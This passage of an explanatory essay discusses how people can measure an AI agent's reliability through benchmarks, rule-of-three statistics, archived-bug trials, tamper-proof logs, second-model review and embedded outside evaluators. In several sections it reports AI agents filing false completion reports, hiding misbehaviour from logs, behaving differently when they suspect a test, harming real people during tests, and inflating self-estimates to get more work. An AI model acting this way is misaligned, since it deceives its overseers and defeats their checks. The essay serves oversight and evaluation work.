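|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Yes | Rarely | Usually hundreds | Yes, often by a program | If somebody reruns it |
| Her own past cases | Yes | Yes | Tens or hundreds | Yes | If she reruns them |
| Logs the agent doesn't write | Yes | Yes | Every delegated task | They show what it did, not whether it worked | For new tasks only |
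| Review by a second model | Often not | Yes | As many as she pays for | Yes, by another model | Either model may change |
| Outside evaluators | Mostly | Rarely | Varies | Yes | For the versions they tested |

Her own past cases come closest to meeting all five, but she may have too few of them.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a share f of tasks, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n tasks without a failure is (1 − f)^n. To find out what a clean record shows, set this chance at 5%:

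(1 − f)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a principal who sees n trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. She needs 300 trials without a failure to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, and 30,000 to show that it fails less than once in ten thousand. If there is one failure, the bound rises to 4.7/n, so 300 trials show only that the rate is below 1.6%.

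An engineer who delegates one repair a week would need almost six years for 300 trials and nearly 600 years for 30,000. No one delegating at that pace can establish from their own experience that disasters are as rare as one in ten thousand. A hundred firms could do so by pooling their records of 300 repairs each.

The number of trials she needs depends on how much a failure can cost. Each task she gives Agent Y saves her 1, and a large failure costs 5,000. After n trials without a large failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is an average loss of 15,000/n per task. Ignoring small failures, she needs 15,000 clean trials before that loss is no more than the 1 she saves. If a backup limits the cost of any failure to 50, she needs only 150 trials, and setting up the backup is much easier than running another 14,850.

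The rule assumes that the checks catch every failure. If they catch only half, 300 apparently clean trials show a failure rate below 2% rather than 1%. Repeated attempts at the same bug also provide less evidence than attempts at new ones, since an agent often gets a given bug right every time or wrong every time. Thirty attempts at each of ten bugs are much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of 300 bugs.

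Ordinary success rates take far fewer trials to establish. Twenty-nine successes in a row are enough to show that an agent beats her break-even probability of 0.90, but an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of managing this. If she allows up to four failures in 100 trials, she gets at least the same assurance, and the agent's chance of passing rises only to 44%. She would need several hundred trials to tell 95% from 90% reliably.

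### Benchmarks and usable work

Benchmarks provide many trials and an independent score, but the score may measure the wrong thing. In August 2025 METR tested this on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, using an agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. The agent's code passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand, including four that had passed, and found that all 15 needed substantial further work before the projects could add them. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and one also had a fault in its core functionality.

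METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to fix the patches that passed. The original programmers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average, so the agent still saved time. But a principal who took "passed" to mean "finished" would have expected to save the full 1.3 hours.

The rule of three works for successes too, but with only four patches the exact formula is better than 3/n. If none of the four is usable, the true share of usable patches could still be as high as 53%. Both projects also have unusually strict standards for documentation and style, so the gap may be smaller for an engineer who only wants the login to work. Hong's more recent test at Epoch AI suggests that the problem persists, because even the models at the top of its index fell short of what the organisation expects of an employee.

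A developer may also have trained its model on tasks much like those in a benchmark. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes this point about alignment tests, where it is hard to tell whether training just taught models to game them. If this also happens with skill tests, a low score is more informative than a high one. An agent that fails half of a benchmark's tidy, clearly specified repairs is unlikely to succeed at 90% of the engineer's repairs, but an agent that passes 95% of the benchmark might still fall short of 90% on the engineer's.

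### Trials on past cases

The engineer can build a better test from 100 bugs that her team has already fixed. For each bug, she restores a copy of the code to its state before the fix and gives the agent the original bug report. She then runs the tests her colleagues wrote at the time to check whether the bug is gone. Somebody reads a random 20 of the patches that pass to see how many the engineer could install unchanged. The agent never touches the live service, so the only loss from a failure is the time spent scoring it.

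She has to make sure the agent can't look up the answer. In METR's study the agent sometimes found the original programmer's fix online, and METR had to exclude those runs. A private archive is safer, but she still needs to remove the later versions of the code from the copy and cut off internet access.

The archived bugs may also be easier than her future ones. The archive contains no bugs that her team gave up on, and the bugs with good tests are often ones that somebody had described clearly. She can partly correct for this by sorting past and future bugs by type and comparing only bugs of the same type, but this leaves fewer trials for each type.

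Such a trial can be worth running if she has enough repairs to delegate before she changes models. Suppose setting up and scoring each of the 100 repairs loses her 0.5, or 50 in total. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, delegating a repair is worth 7.5 and keeping it is worth 5, so she gains 2.5 per repair and recovers the 50 after 20 repairs. If she has only a dozen such repairs a year, that takes 20 months, and by then she will probably be using another model.

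When the developer releases an update, she can run the same 100 bugs again and look at those where the two versions differ. Suppose the old version fixed 90 and the new one fixes 88, failing on six that the old one fixed and fixing four that it didn't. A six-to-four split could easily be luck. If the split were nine to one against the new version, luck would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time, and she should hold back the update. This comparison needs fewer trials than measuring each version's success rate separately, since both are tested on the same bugs.

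### Logs the agent doesn't write

While the agent works, software outside its control can record every command the agent runs and every file it opens. Such a log would have exposed many of the false completion reports described earlier. But it can't show that the work was right. If the agent used the wrong repository, for instance, the log would name that repository, but somebody would still have to know it was the wrong one.

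*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) reports that agents have so far been relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs. But a log helps only if the agent can't tamper with it. Rein therefore argues that companies should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, and protect the software that records and displays it as carefully as any other security system. The engineer should at least store the log where the agent has no permission to write. If she has a second model read the log, she should also allow for text in it that could mislead that model.

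Even well-resourced companies find this difficult. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and both revealed several new weaknesses. A problem can also continue after monitoring detects it. In one OpenAI incident that Rein cites, the company's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

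### Review by a second model

A second model can check every patch cheaply, but how much this helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent that wrote them. Suppose the agent writes 100 patches and 20 are bad. If the second model approves all 80 good patches and rejects 16 of the bad ones, then 80 of the 84 patches it approves (95%) work. With a break-even probability of 0.90, the engineer can install every patch it approves.

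Now suppose that half of the bad patches come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares. The reviewer misses all ten of those and catches eight of the other ten. It then approves 92 patches, of which 80 (87%) work, and she should no longer install them unread. Adding two more reviewers with the same misunderstanding would not help, because all three would miss the same ten.

Models from different companies can share errors too, as they did when they agreed on wrong forecasts for difficult repairs. She can measure the problem by giving the reviewer patches from her archive that she knows to be bad. By the rule of three, a reviewer that catches all of 30 bad patches might still miss up to one in ten. The 30 patches should come from the agent she uses, since patches that people got wrong may fail for different reasons.

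The reviewer is also more useful if it can run a colleague's login tests instead of only reading the patch.

### Outside evaluators

A principal can't get some evidence because only the developer has it, such as what a model did during training or how often the company's monitors caught it misbehaving. Outside evaluators can examine these records if the developer gives them access. The evaluators mostly study whether models are dangerous rather than whether they can repair a login service, so they won't give the engineer a success rate. But they can tell her something about rare and harmful behaviour, which she could never run enough trials to measure herself.

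Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

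OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Transluce, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers. It presents the four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of their respective agreements.

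| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
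| Other limits on publishing | – | Staff remarks need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's own summary of the terms for its publications. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve participating staff. If OpenAI turns down a request for more access, Transluce will report that publicly, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full, unredacted findings.

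OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable, but it has an understanding with OpenAI that a broader assessment will follow in early 2027. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole, but a principal may keep using a faulty version in the meantime.

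METR's work at Anthropic shows how such terms operate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered. Readers therefore know what METR believes but can't check most of its reasons. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR partly disagreed with the company. It accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The review came out sixteen weeks after that date, which is a long time for a principal who needs evidence about the current version.

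In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and ties too close for an auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The published disagreement is some evidence against Gyges's view, but it had little consequence for Anthropic, so it doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major release. Cotra raises the more basic difficulty that companies rarely make standardised, verifiable claims about risk, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

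Outside evaluation is also expensive. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that there is still no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. But every user of a model can rely on the same assessment, so the cost for each principal may be small.

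### When the model suspects a test

A trial predicts a model's behaviour in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for approved users, and found that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this kind of awareness as one reason why testing only a finished model is not enough.

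Suppose a model gets through 3,000 such tests without doing anything harmful. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.1% on how often it does harm. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of these cases and behaves better when it does, only the other 120 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't, and they support a bound of only 2.5%.

That is the pessimistic reading, since a model can suspect that it is being tested without acting any differently. If it has the same suspicion during real work, the test results may carry over. The finding also concerns tests of whether a model misbehaves, which often involve contrived situations. The engineer's archive consists of real bugs, and suspecting a test won't enable an agent to fix a bug it otherwise couldn't. She should worry more about whether the agent takes the same care with the live database as with the copy.

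Making tests more realistic should make agents less likely to suspect they are being tested, but it can be dangerous. In one of its cybersecurity tests, AISI gave agents the internet access that a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and by October it had added tighter internet controls and live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Checking a random sample of the agent's ordinary work is safer, and it avoids suspicion because there is no separate test for the agent to recognise.

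### A staged example

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes supervision that loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the decisions after the fact for the next 400 patients, and a weekly sample after that.

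| Clean cases | Highest plausible failure rate | Bad prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |

Both figures assume that the physicians notice every bad prescription. A physician who sees the AI's choice before deding for herself may miss some, and a reaction to a cream may appear only weeks later. If a harm affects one patient in 2,000, there is a 78% chance that none of the first 500 will experience it. The evidence is weaker still for unusual patients. If one patient in 20 has a condition that rules out one of the treatments, the first 100 include about five such patients, and five cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

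These numbers may still be good enough for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should be minor. The same 500 cases would not justify letting it prescribe drugs that can cause serious harm. The order of the stages also makes sense, because a physician can stop a bad prescription during the first 100 cases, when the evidence is weakest.

The weekly sample matters most after an update. Suppose physicians check 20 cases a week and a new version makes mistakes with 5% of patients. They have a 64% chance of seeing at least one mistake in the first week. If the error rate is 1%, the chance is only 18% a week, and they would need between five and six weeks on average to see one. A regulator could instead send the system back to the first stage after every major update, which would protect patients better but make updates slower and more expensive.

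### Using the model's estimates alongside outside data

Trials measure how often an agent succeeds, but they do not identify which future bugs it will fail to fix. The agent's own estimates of its chances may help with that, even if they are all too high. A mixed design uses outside data to set the overall success rate, as in the outside view, and the agent's estimates to rank tasks by likelihood of success.

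Suppose the engineer asks for an estimate before each trial on her past bugs and calls anything above 85% "high". The agent gives a high estimate for 70% of the bugs it goes on to fix and 30% of those it doesn't, which is an AUROC of 0.70. A high estimate then multiplies the odds of success by 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, whatever number the agent stated. If the agent fixes 80% of bugs overall, a high estimate raises the odds of success from 4 to 9.3, and the probability from 80% to 90%.

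The table shows what this is worth over 100 repairs, using the earlier values of 10 for a success, −40 for a failure and 5 for keeping the task.

| Success rate in trials | Success after a high estimate | Success after a low estimate | Delegate all | Keep all | Delegate only the high ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 39% | −1,000 | 500 | 170 |
| 80% | 90% | 63% | 0 | 500 | 510 |
| 90% | 95% | 79% | 500 | 500 | 680 |

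At 90%, delegating everything is worth the same as keeping everything, and using the agent's estimates to choose which tasks to delegate adds 180 to either. At 80%, using them adds only 10. At 60%, she should keep all the work, and delegating the tasks with high estimates would leave her 330 worse off. The agent might give the same high figure, say 95%, in all three situations, so she can find out which row applies only from the trials.

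If the agent starts to call every bug safe in order to get more work, its ranking becomes useless and the person delegating has only the success rate to rely on. To notice this, or a change after an update, she has to keep recording outcomes and delegate a few low-rated tasks where a failure would do little harm.

The success rate is also uncertain. Even with 200 trials, a rate of 80% is measured only to within about six points. That is enough to choose between the first and last rows of the table, but not always between neighbouring rows.

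### Standing authority

Competence at running a department's budget for a year is harder to test than competence at repairs, which succeed or fail within days and come up often. Budget results arrive slowly, depend on events outside anyone's control and never repeat exactly. One good year is a single trial, which shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%. Ten good years would lower that bound to 26%.

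The principal can get more evidence by checking parts of the job separately. If the agent approves 200 invoices a month and the accounts department finds no mistakes in a year, the error rate is below about 0.13%. She can also have the agent make dated forecasts, such as the range in which next month's computing bill will fall, and score them as the bills come in. To test how it handles fraud, somebody can send it a false invoice or a fake supplier message with new bank details. These checks don't test whether the agent was right to spend money on servers instead of staff.

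To test that larger judgement, she could give the model the accounts up to a past January and ask for that year's budget. But the model may have learned from its training text how the year turned out, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a budget the firm never adopted. Or the agent could draft every decision for a year while a person makes the real ones, and a reviewer who doesn't know which is which could pick the better of each pair. This would be useful, but it measures which decision looks better to the reviewer, and an agent can be good at writing plausible proposals.

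If she can't get enough evidence, she can reduce how much she needs, as the backup did for Agent Y. An agent that controls $20,000 a month and can't sign contracts longer than a month can do only limited harm before somebody reviews its authority. If the review goes well, she can raise the limit.

There are two reasons to ask an AI for 300 clean years when no firm asks that of a finance director. Firms can rely instead on a director's career record, references, audits and her fear of losing the job or being prosecuted, and different directors' mistakes are mostly independent. If each of 100 firms has a director with a 1% chance of ruining it in any year, about one firm a year will fail. If all 100 instead give the job to the same AI agent, which has a flaw that appears only in conditions that arise about once a century, the average is the same but all 100 firms fail in the same year. There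 is an 82% chance that those conditions don't arise in the first 20 years, which would give the firms 2,000 clean years between them. The rule of three would then put the risk below 0.15% a year when it is really 1%, because the rule assumes independent trials and these firms all rely on the same agent.
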